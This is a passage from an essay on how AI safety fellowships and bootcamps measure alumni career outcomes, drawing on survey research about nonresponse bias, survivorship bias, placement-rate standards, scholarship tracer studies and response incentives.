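The North Carolina study is the best evidence against assuming a large bias, because one of its questions was whether graduates had left the field. Morgan and colleagues compared the pilot's respondents with the 144 people who answered only the follow-up questionnaire or answered it first. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they had left library work, or in pay, career satisfaction, employment status or type of work. The only significant difference was that men made up 16% of the pilot group and 10% of the follow-up group.

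This null result is weaker than it looks. With 269 people in one group and 144 in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of eight or nine percentage points in the share who had left. The groups also seem to overlap. The follow-up invited people to complete the full survey too, which raised the number of completed surveys from 224 to 281. If the comparison counted these 57 late completions among the pilot's respondents, as the figure of 269 suggests, some people were in both groups, which would make the groups look more alike.

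Leaving the field may also be harder to admit for AI safety alumni than for librarians. A librarian who leaves library work has little reason to hide it from a university research project, but an alumnus of a safety fellowship may feel that he has let down the people who paid for his training and are now asking about his career.

Lambert and Miller (2014), in *Lower Response Rates on Alumni Surveys Might Not Mean Lower Response Representativeness*, also found little difference. At six institutions, they compared arts alumni who answered the Strategic National Arts Alumni Project survey in 2010 with members of the same graduating classes (2000 and 2005 to 2009) who had answered a different survey as seniors. The alumni closely resembled the seniors in demographic traits and satisfaction with their institution.

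But the seniors were respondents too, so both surveys could have missed the same disengaged students. Satisfaction can also change after graduation, and a real decline could go unnoticed if the least satisfied alumni stopped answering. Most importantly, seniors have no alumni careers yet, so the comparison can't show whether arts graduates with good jobs were more likely to reply. A safety program that made the same comparison with its last-day survey would learn whether its later respondents had been unusually enthusiastic at the end of the program, but not whether they had been unusually successful since.

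### Late answers as a stand-in for missing ones

A program that has only its respondents' answers can still look for signs of nonresponse bias by comparing early replies with late ones. People who reply only after three reminders almost didn't reply, so they may resemble the people who never did. If 80% of early respondents and 60% of late ones work in AI safety, the share among nonrespondents might be 60% or lower.

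*Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys* (1977), by the marketing researchers J. Scott Armstrong and Terry Overton, is a classic defense of this method. They applied it to published mail surveys by extending the trend between early and late answers to people who did not respond. The trend correctly predicted the direction of the bias and gave much better estimates of its size than making no correction. Armstrong and Overton note that many earlier researchers had concluded that valid estimates were impossible.

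Lin and Schaeffer (1995), in *Using Survey Participants to Estimate the Impact of Nonparticipation*, got less encouraging results when they tested two versions of the idea on survey estimates of child support awards and payments in Wisconsin. Neither version detected the true extent of the bias. One assumes a "continuum of resistance", with people interviewed after a single call at one end and people who never take part at the other. The other assumes that there are different classes of nonparticipants, and looks for participants who resemble each class. For example, people who refused at first and later agreed might stand in for those who kept refusing.

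The Maryland data show how the method can fail for alumni. Of the people who took part after one or two calls, 38.6% had donated. Olson and Kennedy's results for each number of calls imply that about 37.5% of those who needed more calls had donated. Using these later respondents as a stand-in for nonrespondents would give an estimate of 37.6% for the whole sample, when the true share was 29.4%. Adding the 73 people who refused at first but were later persuaded to take part also did little to correct the estimated share of association members, which fell from 14.5% to 14.4%, when the true share was 9.3%.

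Later respondents were a better guide to nonrespondents on a question unrelated to engagement. About 72% of them had withdrawn from a course, close to the 70% of nonrespondents who had, compared with 65% of those who answered within two calls. The number of calls probably depended on how often people were at home or free to talk, which had more to do with their study records than with their loyalty to the university. For a safety program's job figure, where loyalty may matter a great deal, late answers could give false reassurance.

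The Bureau of Educational and Cultural Affairs nevertheless recommends a version of the method because it needs no extra data. Analysts test whether answers change with the number of days people took to respond. If they find no significant relationship, they conclude that nonrespondents are unlikely to differ from respondents. In the bureau's example, a survey about bringing exchange participants home during the pandemic, the p-value was 0.34, and the bureau concluded that there was no relationship. A p-value that high shows only that the test did not detect a relationship. The Maryland donation figures also barely changed with extra calls, yet they were far off.

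Early and late respondents often give similar answers. Fosnacht (2017), in *How important are high response rates for college surveys*, describes a study by Perneger and colleagues in which estimates from the first 30% of the sample to respond were within a tenth of a standard deviation of estimates from the full 70% who eventually responded. This is good evidence that the later answers made little difference to the estimates, but much weaker evidence about the 30% who never answered.

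MATS's correction to its 2024 report is a small example of late answers that did make a difference. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents, or five people, worked on AI capabilities. It then found that two of these five had not finished the program before the winter of 2023–24, so they were outside the survey's scope. Two of the other three had first answered in September 2024, after the cutoff for the statistics. That left one person out of 72, or 1.4%. Adding the two late answers would raise the share to 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS called this figure misrepresentative because several other alumni from the same rounds had also answered in September or later.

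The 1.4% that MATS kept is probably too low, though MATS is right that one can't add only the late answers that mention capabilities. These rounds had about 157 alumni, so even if all of them had answered and only the three who reported capabilities work were doing it, the share would be 1.9%. The 1.4% could be correct for early to mid-2024 only if at least one of the two who reported it late started that work after the cutoff. If the late group also included, say, five alumni who didn't work on capabilities, the share among everyone who had answered would be 3 of 79, or 3.8%. MATS could settle the matter by publishing the number of late answers and recalculating every percentage with all of them included.

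## Survivorship bias: who has left the count before any survey is sent

An outcome figure can be wrong even if everyone who gets the survey answers it. Suppose 40 people start a bootcamp and 30 finish. Staff survey the 30, all of them reply, and 15 work in AI safety, so the program publishes 50%. Of the ten who left early, one works in the field. The share for the whole cohort is 16 out of 40, or 40%. The published figure is ten percentage points too high for the people who started, even though there was no nonresponse bias.

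Survivorship bias is the outcome figure among those who passed a later filter, minus the figure for everyone who was there before it. As with nonresponse, it equals the share of people missing times the difference between the two groups. Here 25% of the cohort did not pass and the groups differ by 40 points (50% against 10%), so the bias is ten points. Survivorship bias is harder to notice than nonresponse bias, because a reader can tell from a response rate of 46% that most alumni are missing, but can't tell from a response rate of 100% that ten people left before the survey.

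### Mutual funds that vanish from the record

Finance researchers have measured this bias in mutual funds. Funds that do badly often close or merge into others, so an average of today's funds leaves them out. Swedroe, in *How Survivorship Biases Happen*, describes a study by the research firm Lipper of the 568 stock funds that existed in 1986. Their average return that year was 13.4%. By 1996, 24% of the funds had disappeared, and the average 1986 return of the remaining ones was 14.7%. If both are simple averages, the missing funds must have averaged about 9.3% in 1986, or 5.4 percentage points less than the survivors.

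Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided survivorship bias by tracking every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they calculated its return from the terms of the merger, so its record did not stop there. A safety program can do the same if, on the first day of each round, it saves a list of everyone who started.

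The bias also grows with time. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) estimated it at 0.17 percentage points of annual return in one-year samples, 0.43 points in five-year samples and about one point in samples longer than fifteen years. These sizes don't carry over to careers, but a program that looks for its alumni after five years will probably have lost track of more of them than one that looks after six months, and those alumni are unlikely to be typical.

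### Where alumni drop out of the count

The first people missing from the count are those who leave a program before it ends. Most of them presumably lost interest or found the work too hard, so omitting them raises the share of participants reported to have jobs. Omitting someone who left because a safety organization hired them halfway through lowers it. Counting everyone who started corrects both errors. This makes little difference for ARENA's eighth round, because only one of the 27 starters did not finish. Including that person changes the share with confirmed jobs from 23% to 22%, or to 26% if they also had a job. The difference could be large for an online course that loses a third of its students.

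Mailing lists shrink after the program ends because people unsubscribe and staff delete addresses that bounce. If alumni who have left the field unsubscribe more often, the measured share still in the field rises. Removing people from the list also raises the response rate. A program that gets 40 replies from 100 alumni has a response rate of 40%, but if it first removes 20 people who unsubscribed, the same 40 replies give it a response rate of 50%. The right denominator is the whole original cohort. The program should respect requests for no more email, but it can still count those people as alumni with unknown outcomes.

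An alumni page that features only successes suggests a success rate close to 100%, whatever the real rate is. Dividing the number of people featured by the number who could have been featured gives a minimum rate instead. ERA's page features 27 of its roughly 200 fellows, or about 13%, but the real share in relevant jobs could be several times that.

Whole programs can disappear too. If programs with poor results are more likely to lose their funding, the average outcome among programs running today will be higher than the average for the whole field. Researchers can correct for this with the method Elton and his co-authors used, starting from every program that was running in some past year. That requires records, which may be lost when staff leave. In 2025 Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, warned donors that it might have to disband its team when its funding expired in June.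 It survived, but closing would have made it much harder to follow up its 3,500 participants.

Putting failed programs back into the average can introduce another bias. CFA Institute (2013) summarizes research on "reverse survivorship bias" in mutual funds. Some funds lose their investors after bad luck rather than bad management, so including their returns can make managers look less skilled than they are. One estimate of the effect is 0.43 percentage points. Likewise, a small fellowship that closed after one unlucky round belongs in any count of alumni outcomes, but its last figure probably understates how good it was.

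Figures for alumni "still in the field" can be too high or too low. Suppose 40 of a program's 100 alumni found safety jobs and 36 of them are still in the field three years later. That is 90% of those who found jobs but only 36% of all alumni. If the question is how many alumni have ever worked in AI safety, a count of current workers is too low because it misses the four who left. A program can fix both problems by dating its count, using everyone who started the program as the denominator, and reporting the number who have ever worked in the field separately from the number who work in it now.

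MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension phase reports that 61% of scholars were working full-time on AI safety within five months. All 36 scholars in the extension had continued after the main program, so the 61% does not describe everyone who started MATS. It probably means 22 out of 36, but it would also fit 11 out of 18. The other career percentages beside it (22%, 33% and 6%) fit a total of 18 too, so a reader can't rule out that the count includes only half the scholars.

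### The hackathon funnel

Hackathons lose people faster than any other kind of program. In a hypothetical hackathon, 500 people sign up, 200 submit a project, and 20 enter a follow-on fellowship. Twelve of those 20 later work in AI safety, and nobody tracks the other 480 people who signed up.

| Denominator | People | Known to work in the field | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the fellowship | 20 | 60% | 60% |
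| Submitted a project | 200 | 6% | 96% |
| Signed up | 500 | 2.4% | 98.4% |

The 60% is an actual rate because the organizers know what happened to all 20 fellows. The 6% and the 2.4% are only minimums. The corresponding maximums are implausibly high, but even a modest assumption about the 480 people who signed up but did not become fellows changes the result. If 5% of them work in the field, that adds 24 people and raises the share of sign-ups who do from 2.4% to 7.2%. Two thirds of the hackathon's alumni in AI safety would then be people who never entered the fellowship.

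The right denominator depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to join the fellowship would want the 60% figure, while a donor funding the hackathon should use all 500 as the denominator. Quoting 60% to that donor would be misleading because the organizers chose the 20 fellows for their promise.

Real programs can lose a larger share of people at the start. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an organizer's account of one site of a 2026 hackathon, reports that 179 people applied, 33 came on the first day and 25 submitted a report. Afterwards, 16 people at the hub answered one survey and nine answered another. The 16 are 64% of those who submitted, 48% of those who came and 9% of those who applied. They were mostly people who had enjoyed the weekend enough to stay, so their answers about it probably skew positive.

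### What Apart Research has published

Apart Research invites the best hackathon teams into further programs. In November 2025 it reported more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 485 research reports, 105 fellows and "30 placements at 20+ organizations". It gave no denominator for the placements. Thirty is 29% of the number of fellows or about 0.6% of the number of participants.

Neither percentage is quite right. One engineer Apart features joined the evaluation organization METR largely because of a hackathon project, so some of the 30 may not have been fellows when they were hired. The 5,000 may count people more than once if they entered several hackathons, and it includes recent participants who have had little time to change careers. In its mid-2025 appeal, Apart counted 26 placements and 3,500 participants, or 0.7%. The ratio fell over the following months because the number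 of participants grew faster than the number of placements.

The 30 is also a minimum. In the comments on Apart Research's 2023 funding request, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a donor suggested tracking participants' careers over time. Apart's chief executive replied that it had lacked the capacity to track everyone and that its data was not comprehensive. In November 2025 Apart still described its past tracking of participants at local sites as limited. Organizers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had told it of further career changes, and it said it was working on better tracking.

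Apart argues that losing people along the way is "a feature", because it wants to spend its money on the most promising participants and projects. That is a fair defense of a low percentage, since a hackathon that costs little per person and finds a few excellent researchers could be worth the money at 0.6%. But selecting people this way makes it more important to follow the other 99%, because Apart can learn whether it picked the right people only by finding out what happened to those it let go.

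A donor can avoid choosing a denominator for the placement rate by dividing total spending by the number of placements instead. Any placements missing from the count then make the cost per placement look too high. This figure also doesn't show how many of the 30 would have found safety jobs anyway.

### When placement rates become marketing

Coding schools have advertised placement rates for years, and in one case the advertised rate was much higher than the internal one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2024) concerns BloomTech, a for-profit school previously called Lambda School, and its chief executive, Austen Allred. Most students agreed to pay the school a share of their future income. The CFPB found that BloomTech claimed between 2017 and 2019 that 86% of students were hired within six months, and later advertised rates of at least 71%. Its private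 reports to investors consistently showed rates closer to 50%. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%.

Allred also tweeted that one cohort had a 100% placement rate, and later acknowledged in a private message that the sample was one student. This is a small example of survivorship bias, since someone who can choose the cohort after seeing the results can usually find one with a perfect rate. The CFPB attributes the lower figures to "more accurate methodologies" but does not explain how BloomTech arrived at 86%, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from leaving graduates out.

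BloomTech and Allred agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The order bars them from misrepresenting job-placement rates when selling financial products, and they had to pay penalties of $64,235 and $100,000 respectively. The CFPB has since ended or weakened many of its orders, but *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, 2026) does not list BloomTech's among them.

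The parallel with safety programs has limits. The CFPB had authority over BloomTech because the school lent students money, and a fellowship that lends nothing would not fall under the same rules. Nothing suggests that any safety program keeps a second, lower figure for private use. But readers can't check a bare percentage, whether it is BloomTech's 86% or LASR Labs's 90%.

### Who may be left out

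Some coding schools have agreed to common rules through the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR). CIRR's *Standards and Implementation Governing Outcomes Reports for 2022 Graduates* (2024) requires schools to ask students about their plans at the start of the course, and to send an auditor the answers and a list of everyone enrolled by the third day of class. A school may exclude graduates from its placement rate only if they lacked permission to work in the country where they studied, or said at the start that they did not intend to take a new job in the field within 360 days. The second exclusion covers people who planned to stay with their employer, continue their education or learn for its own sake.

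Students can correct a mistake in their answers but can't revise an answer because they changed their minds. CIRR explains that schools might otherwise hide poor results by pressing students to change their stated intent. Graduates who later stop looking for work because of illness or family, or who go back to university, stay in the denominator.

So do graduates the school can't reach. Each job-seeking graduate starts out as "still seeking a job", and the school needs documentation to record anything else. It can use the category "could not contact" only after at least four attempts through two means of communication. (Students who died, went to prison or were called up for military service during the course don't count as enrolled at all.)

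The CIRR (2024) report template includes invented data that show how much these rules matter. Of 19 graduates, 14 had intended to find a job in the field, and nine of those 14 had one within 360 days.

| Who is in the denominator | People | Share with a job in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Job-seeking graduates, without the one nobody could reach and the one who stopped looking | 12 | 75% |
| Job-seeking graduates (CIRR's rule) | 14 | 64% |
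| All graduates | 19 | 47% |
| All graduates and the four students who withdrew | 23 | 39% |

CIRR's rate still excludes students who withdrew, but the template shows them separately. It also has a row for graduates hired by the school itself, three of the 14 in this example. Without that row, a school could raise its rate by hiring its own graduates as teaching assistants.

The time window also needs a rule. In the template, the rate is 50% after 180 days and 64% after 360 days. CIRR has been moving from the shorter window to the longer one. CIRR's *Real Data From Schools Committed to Transparency* notes that schools could use either for 2022–2023, which makes that year's reports harder to compare. Advertisements may not combine results from more than 12 months, and Talos's figure for 2022 to 2025 would exceed that limit.

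CIRR membership is voluntary, and CIRR's rules can't correct for which schools join. A school with poor results has little reason to join, so the average among members probably overstates how well coding schools do in general.

The case for excluding some people from the count is strong. A civil servant may take a course on AI policy to do her current job better, with no plan to leave it. Counting her as a failure would give the program a reason to reject people like her, even if teaching them is among the most useful things it does. The same goes for an undergraduate who has three years of study left.

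A job placement rate that excludes some graduates has to leave them out of both the numerator and the denominator. McComis (2025) proposes US federal rules that would let schools exclude certain students in this way. Suppose 20 of 100 graduates were not looking for a job, but four of them got one anyway, and 40 of the other 80 also got jobs. The rate among job seekers is 40 out of 80, or 50%. A school that removes the 20 from the denominator but keeps the four in the numerator gets 44 out of 80, or 55%.

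Safety programs would also need to exclude from the count people who already have a safety job or an offer when they arrive. In ARENA's eighth round, excluding them would leave 20 of the 26 people who finished. A program could publish the placement rate for those 20 a year later, along with the number of people it excluded and the rate for everyone who started.

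## Tracer studies of graduates and scholarship holders

A *tracer study* surveys graduates or scholarship holders some time after they finish, to learn what became of them. Some European countries have run national ones since about the 1980s, so universities and scholarship bodies have far more experience with missing alumni than AI safety programs do. *Carrying out tracer studies* (Schomburg, 2016) gives step-by-step instructions for people who have never run one. The European Training Foundation, an EU agency, commissioned the guide and published it with the International Labour Organization and Cedefop, the EU's center for vocational training.

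### How a tracer study works

A tracer study first needs a complete list of people. Schomburg recommends including everyone who graduated in the same year and surveying them one to two years later. The fixed delay lets readers compare one year's graduates with the next. Talos's 70% combines fellows from 2022, who had about three years to find a role, with fellows from 2025, who may have had only a few months. A large 2025 round could lower the figure even if every round eventually did equally well. Schomburg's rule covers only graduates, but a safety program should list everyone who started.

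The organizers also need contact details that will still work when the survey goes out. They are easiest to collect before people leave, when staff can ask for a private email address, a phone number and perhaps the name of someone who will know where the person is.

The core questions should stay the same every year. Schomburg provides a short questionnaire that needs few changes and a longer set of modules to choose from, both built from questions tested in earlier surveys. The usual topics include how long the first job search took, current employment, job title, type of contract, pay, and how well the job matches the training. Some tracer studies use much longer questionnaires, such as a survey of over 40,000 graduates in Europe and Japan that had 16 pages and about 600 variables. A safety program could manage with five or six questions, as long as it kept the same definition of a safety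 job in every round.

People can answer on paper, online or by phone, and interviewers type phone answers straight into the online form. Afterwards the organizers write a report on their methods, which Schomburg considers necessary for credible results. For outcome figures, the most useful part of such a report is the account of how many people didn't answer, how many of them never got the survey, and how nonrespondents compare with respondents in the organizers' records.

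In a traditional national tracer study, a ministry has a research institute run the survey, and the schools do little more than supply addresses. Schomburg's guide is mainly for schools and universities that want to run their own surveys, which lets them connect graduates' careers to particular courses. The drawback is that an institution surveying its own graduates has an interest in favorable answers.

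### The UK's Commonwealth Scholarships

Scholarship schemes are the closest parallel to AI safety fellowships. They are selective and international, and the organizations that run them have to show funders that the money did some good.

The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission pays for people from other Commonwealth countries to study in the UK. *Successes and complexities* (Mawer, Quraishi and Day, 2016) analyzes a survey of people who held its awards between 1960 and 2012. The Commission emailed 6,764 alumni over four years. About 18.3% of the emails bounced, and 36.6% of the remaining recipients answered. Counting the alumni whose emails bounced as nonrespondents would lower the response rate to about 30%.

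The larger gap was in the mailing list, which had no one for about three quarters of the more than 25,000 awards the UK had made since 1960. The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission correctly wrote in its online summary that it had surveyed "100%" of the network members whose current contact details it held, but the number who answered, 2,090, was only about 8% of the number of awards.

Mawer and colleagues acknowledge that the contact list favored recent scholars, and older ones whom staff had found online or through another scholar. It tended to exclude people who had had a bad experience and wanted no further contact. Alumni with visible careers were therefore easier to find, and satisfied alumni were more likely to stay on the list, so the list was biased before anyone decided whether to respond.

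To check for bias, the Commission compared respondents with all award holders, including those outside the alumni network. The two groups were similar in gender, age, type of degree, selection scores and the time doctoral students took to submit their theses, though Australasians and Canadians were somewhat overrepresented. This check is better than most because selection scores and submission times partly indicate how promising people were, but all these measures predate the careers being studied. The report's section on missing data mainly covers groups with few respondents, such as the ten scholars from the Pacific, and barely addresses whether alumni who did not respond had done worse.

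The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's *65th Anniversary Commonwealth Alumni Census* (2024) went to 15,961 people, of whom 3,432 (22%) completed it. The earlier response rate was 36.6%, but the 22% seems to count bounced emails as nonresponse, which would exaggerate the decline. The Commission also had addresses for about half of its awards, up from a quarter, so respondents rose from about 8% of all awards to 11% even though the response rate fell.

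Each person in the 2024 census got a personal link to a form already filled in with the job the Commission had on record, and 38% confirmed that it was still correct. This saves people time, and a program could easily copy it. But someone in a hurry might click "correct" on a job they left last year.

Recent cohorts were easier to reach. The Commission awarded 50 Rutherford Fellowships in 2017, and 19 of the recipients (38%) completed the census seven years later. That is more than three times the share for all awards since 1960, although some of the earliest scholars have presumably died.

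### The Australia Awards

The Australian government also funds scholarships, mostly for people from developing countries, and since 2016 it has paid for a research unit to trace them. The Australia Awards Global Tracer Facility's *Tracer Survey Report Year 2 2017-18* covers people who finished between 1996 and 2005. The government's database had an email address or phone number for only 31% of them, compared with 50% of those who finished between 2006 and 2010. The researchers asked Australian embassies and other posts for help, and 16 sent data. After what they describe as substantial work, the researchers could contact 500 more people.

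Hsien and Edwards (2023) invited all alumni with a working email address to take the *Australia Awards Alumni Global Tracer Survey 2022*, whatever year they had finished. The table compares the two Australian surveys with the two British ones.

| Survey | Everyone | Asked | Answered | Published response rate | Answered, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2012–2015 | Over 25,000 awards | About 5,500, plus a small catch-up survey | 2,090 | 36.6% | About 8% |
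| UK, 2024 | Over 31,000 awards | 15,961 | 3,432 | 22% | 11% |
| Australia, 2017–18 | 13,702 alumni | 4,675 | 1,072 | 22.9% | 8% |
| Australia, 2022 | 47,826 alumni | 21,275 | 5,116 | 24% | 11% |

Hsien and Edwards publish the counts needed for the last column and warn that some of the "valid" addresses may be accounts nobody reads. But they describe the data as an accurate representation of the alumni population, with a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points. The usual formula gives this margin if the 5,116 respondents are treated as a random sample of the 21,275 people invited. They were not a random sample, and the formula leaves out the 26,551 people without a working address.

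The difference matters for their headline results. Of the respondents, 97% said the award had benefited their work and career opportunities. If all 5,116 answered that question, the worst-case bounds on the share of all 47,826 alumni who would say this are 10% and nearly 100%. The true share is surely far above 10%, but that conclusion rests on a judgment about scholarships, not on the margin of error.

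Only 35.6% of respondents were new; the rest had answered an earlier survey by the same unit. Repeating a survey every year or two can collect a lot of data on engaged alumni without adding much about the others.

Loss of contact may even explain an apparent benefit of the scholarships. Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Global Impact of Australian Aid Scholarships*, combined three surveys with about 6,300 respondents. Of those who had graduated within the past five years, 53% strongly agreed that their award had led them to introduce improvements at work, compared with 61% of those who had finished more than 15 years earlier. Edwards and colleagues suggest that older alumni have had more opportunities, or that the award has a lasting effect. But alumni who are still in touch after 15 years may also be the ones who valued the award most. An AI safety program that surveyed all its past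 rounds at once could see the same pattern and mistake it for growing impact.

In the same report, Edwards and colleagues write that there is little doubt that "every one of the more than 80,000 alumni" since the 1950s has gained significantly. Their respondents number about 8% of that total, and all studied in the mid-1990s or later.

A better response rate would not remove every bias. *Scholarships and the aid program (part two)* (Devpolicy, 2014) describes a survey of Kenyan, Mozambican and Ugandan alumni of Australian universities that received 111 replies from 373 valid addresses. It notes that the respondents were biased because they had benefited from the program themselves. People who owe their degree to a scholarship may rate it generously, so asking for their job title and employer is safer than asking whether the program helped.

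### Response rates under different ties

Australia's global surveys of its scholarship alumni usually get answers from about a quarter of the people they reach. The 2020 round got 25.9%, according to the Australia Awards Global Tracer Facility's *Alumni Survey 2020*. *Australia Awards Alumni Longitudinal Global Tracer Survey 2023* (Radloff, Haddow and Edwards, 2024) reports a response rate of 61.5%, but that survey used phone calls as well as email and approached only people who had already answered in 2019. Of those 2,617 people, 2,256 were still contactable and 1,388 answered, or 53% of the original group. The Australia Awards Global Tracer Facility's *Alumni Growth* reports 46.1% for a similar repeat survey in 2021. Unlike a single survey, these repeat surveys can show how the same people's careers changed, but they still leave out anyone who was missing from the first round. Radloff and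 colleagues recommend that a future study begin earlier, perhaps while people are still on their scholarships.

Surveying alumni soon after they leave also helps. Australia Awards in Indonesia surveys alumni one and three years after they return home. It got responses from 62% of 537 alumni in 2022 and 54% of 386 in 2023.

The highest response rate comes from students who are still in their program. Malengo is a charity that helps Ugandans from poor families study for a bachelor's degree in Germany, and they repay the cost from their later income. *Malengo Impact Model Update, Fall 2025* (Haushofer and Nerland, 2025) reports that 89% of its current students answered a survey in September 2025. Some were still receiving stipends, and the repayment contract requires students to report changes of address and supply income information and tax returns, with financial penalties if they don't.

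Such a strong tie makes people easier to reach, but it may also affect their answers. In the same survey, 93% of students said they definitely or maybe wanted to stay in Germany after graduating. Staying is what Malengo hopes for, and a student who depends on its support might hesitate to say otherwise. (Almost all of them were in fact still there: only two of about 250 had gone back to Uganda.)

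Malengo's randomized trial is more relevant to programs without such a hold on their alumni, because it suggests that a well-funded research team can reach many people who have no obligation to it. Researchers interviewed 81% of 318 applicants, about half of whom had not been given a place. Even if they interviewed all 157 people in the program, they must also have interviewed more than 60% of the others.

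Generation, a nonprofit that trains mostly unemployed people for work, surveys its graduates for up to five years. Generation (2024) reported an average response rate of 41% for its 2024 survey, up from 27% in 2023, but did not explain the increase. Rates in India and Kenya were closer to 60%. The web summary of Generation's *2025 Global Alumni Survey* (2025) gives the number of respondents (4,691) but no response rate.

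In both the 2024 and 2025 surveys, 76% of respondents who had graduated two to five years earlier were employed. If 41% of that group responded in 2024, the true share that year was between 31%, if no nonrespondents were employed, and 90%, if all of them were. The share may have stayed at 76% because employment held steady or because similar people responded both years.

Ranking these organizations by response rate would be a mistake, because the rates cover different groups at different times. Malengo's 89% is for current students, Radloff and colleagues' 61.5% is for people who had answered before, and Generation's 41% is an average for graduates up to five years out, though Generation doesn't specify how it was averaged. ARENA gets everyone to answer on the last day, but that doesn't mean it knows more about its alumni's careers than Australia does about its graduates'. It would be fairer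 to compare the share of everyone who started that each organization had heard from at the same interval after they left.

### Criticism of the Summit schools report

Organizations tend to describe their response rates favorably, whatever the rate. Hsien and Edwards call 24% "relatively strong". The Mastercard Foundation describes an estimated 30% from its scholarship alumni as "rather impressive for a first-time e-survey", and Generation calls 41% "robust".

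Summit Public Schools, a US charter school network, surveyed people who had left four of its high schools between 2007 and 2014. In its 2021 report, Summit called the response rate of 43.3% (632 of 1,459) high by the standards of alumni research. Amrein-Beardsley (2022) publicly disputed this in *NEPC Review*, writing for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder. One of the studies Summit cited in support had described its own 43% response rate as high without giving a reason, and another had aimed for 50% to 90% and got 20% to 30%.

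The evidence on nonresponse bias shows that the response rate alone proves little either way. Amrein-Beardsley's criticism of Summit's salary figure for alumni from poor families is more damaging. Summit reported that 46.5% of these alumni who worked full-time earned more than $60,000 a year, but didn't say how many people that was. Alumni from poor families were among the most underrepresented in the survey, and Summit itself had acknowledged that people who had lost their jobs or fallen ill during the pandemic would be less likely to answer. The salary figure therefore came from the part of the survey where bias was most likely.

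Amrein-Beardsley also criticized Summit's main claim, that its alumni complete college at nearly twice the national rate. Summit supplemented its survey for this figure with a national database of student records and searches for missing alumni on LinkedIn, Facebook and Google. That makes nonresponse less of a concern, but the comparison was poor. Summit compared its alumni's 54.8% completion rate with the 33% of people holding a degree among all American adults, including 18-year-olds and people who left school decades ago.

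The review proposes a different benchmark, the 59% to 64% of students at four-year colleges who graduate within six years. Summit's equivalent six-year figure was 49.9%. But this comparison seems unfair in the other direction, because Summit's figure includes all its alumni, while the national one leaves out everyone who never started at a four-year college. A safety program that compares its placement rate with another program's can make either mistake.

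Summit described the study as internal and then issued a press release about it. Amrein-Beardsley judged that the data might be useful to Summit but could not support public claims. The same judgment applies to a fellowship that surveys alumni to improve its curriculum and later puts the best percentage in a funding appeal.

### What a small program can copy

A program with 30 to 150 people can do most of what a good tracer study requires, and some of it more easily than a government can. Suppose a fellowship has 60 participants a year. On the first day, staff save the list of names and collect a private email address and phone number from each person. A year after the program ends, they send everyone the same six questions, and 30 people reply. Calling the other 30 for 15 minutes each would take less than eight hours, plus time spent on unanswered calls. Australia would have to call over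 40,000 people to do the same. If 18 of the 30 respond, the program has heard from 80% of everyone who started, and its worst-case bounds are 20 percentage points apart.

Staff can also ask participants to agree in advance to complete surveys after the program. ML4Good does this at its bootcamps, which have about 20 participants each, according to Gergő Gaspar's interview with Carolina Oliveira, who was then on its staff. Participants don't sign anything, because paperwork would mean more work for the organizers. ML4Good has little further contact with them apart from occasional meetups and updates.

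An unsigned promise is much weaker than Malengo's contract, and Oliveira gave no response rate to show how well it works. But it takes almost no effort, and staff can mention it when they email participants later. Its effect is probably weakest on people who leave the field, whose answers the program most needs. Saying at the start that the survey is for everyone, including people who decide against working in AI safety, may help. ML4Good was running 12 bootcamps that year, so it could have asked for a signature at half of them and compared the response rates a year later, although with about 240 people only a large difference would have been detectable.

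The method report can be a single paragraph stating how many people started, how many the program could contact, how many answered and when, and what counted as a safety job. Several programs could also share a questionnaire and have an outsider send it, so that alumni would not have to tell the people who trained them that they had changed careers. Schomburg recommends networks of this kind for schools with little money.

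In a cohort of 30, each person accounts for more than three percentage points, so differences between rounds or between kinds of participant are mostly noise. Even Germany's national survey, with 6,000 to 12,000 participants, was too small to give results for individual universities. National statistics offices can survey whole graduating classes with the same questions, weight the answers, and in some countries check them against tax records. A fellowship can't build any of that itself, but it may be able to use what a statistics office already has.

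## Incentives and repeated follow-up

A program that has emailed its alumni and heard from half of them can offer money for a response or keep asking. Either step usually raises the response rate, but whether it makes the outcome figure more accurate depends on who the additional respondents are.

Suppose a program has 100 alumni, 50 of whom work in AI safety. At first 40 reply, and 30 of them work in the field, so the estimated share is 75%. Staff then offer the others $50 each to reply and get 20 more responses. If 15 of those 20 work in the field, the estimate stays at 75%, and the program has spent $1,000 to raise its response rate from 40% to 60% without reducing the error. If only five do, the estimate falls to 58% (35 of 60), much closer to the true 50%. If all 20 do, it rises to 83% (50 of 60).

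### Prepaid, promised and lottery incentives

*Incentives* (Pforr, 2016), another GESIS guideline, distinguishes incentives by when people get them. Everyone in the sample gets a prepaid incentive in advance, whether or not they answer, while only respondents get a conditional (or promised) one. Lotteries usually offer respondents a chance at a prize instead of a certain payment.

*The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (Singer and Ye, 2013) reviewed research published since 2002. According to a summary by Tremendous, a company that sells incentive payments, Singer and Ye found that money raises response rates more than gifts, and that prepaid incentives work better than promised ones or lotteries. Larger amounts bring more responses, but each extra dollar adds less. Incentives also have more effect where few people would answer without them, which is often the case for alumni surveys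 sent years later. Singer and Ye found no good evidence on how large a payment should be.

The usual explanation for the advantage of paying in advance is reciprocity, meaning that people who get a small favor feel they should return it. The advantage probably has little to do with wages, since a $5 bill is poor pay for a long questionnaire.

It is less clear whether splitting an incentive into two payments helps. *Evaluation of Offering an Electronic Gift Card and a Second Incentive* (Yan, Arrue and Cantor, 2026) found that $2 in cash at first and $3 later brought a higher response rate and less nonresponse bias than $5 in cash at once, but the same was not true of Amazon gift cards. In a test by the research organization NORC, two payments of $5 did no better than a single $10. Safety programs have alumni in many countries and would almost certainly pay electronically, so the gift card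 result is more relevant to them than the cash result.

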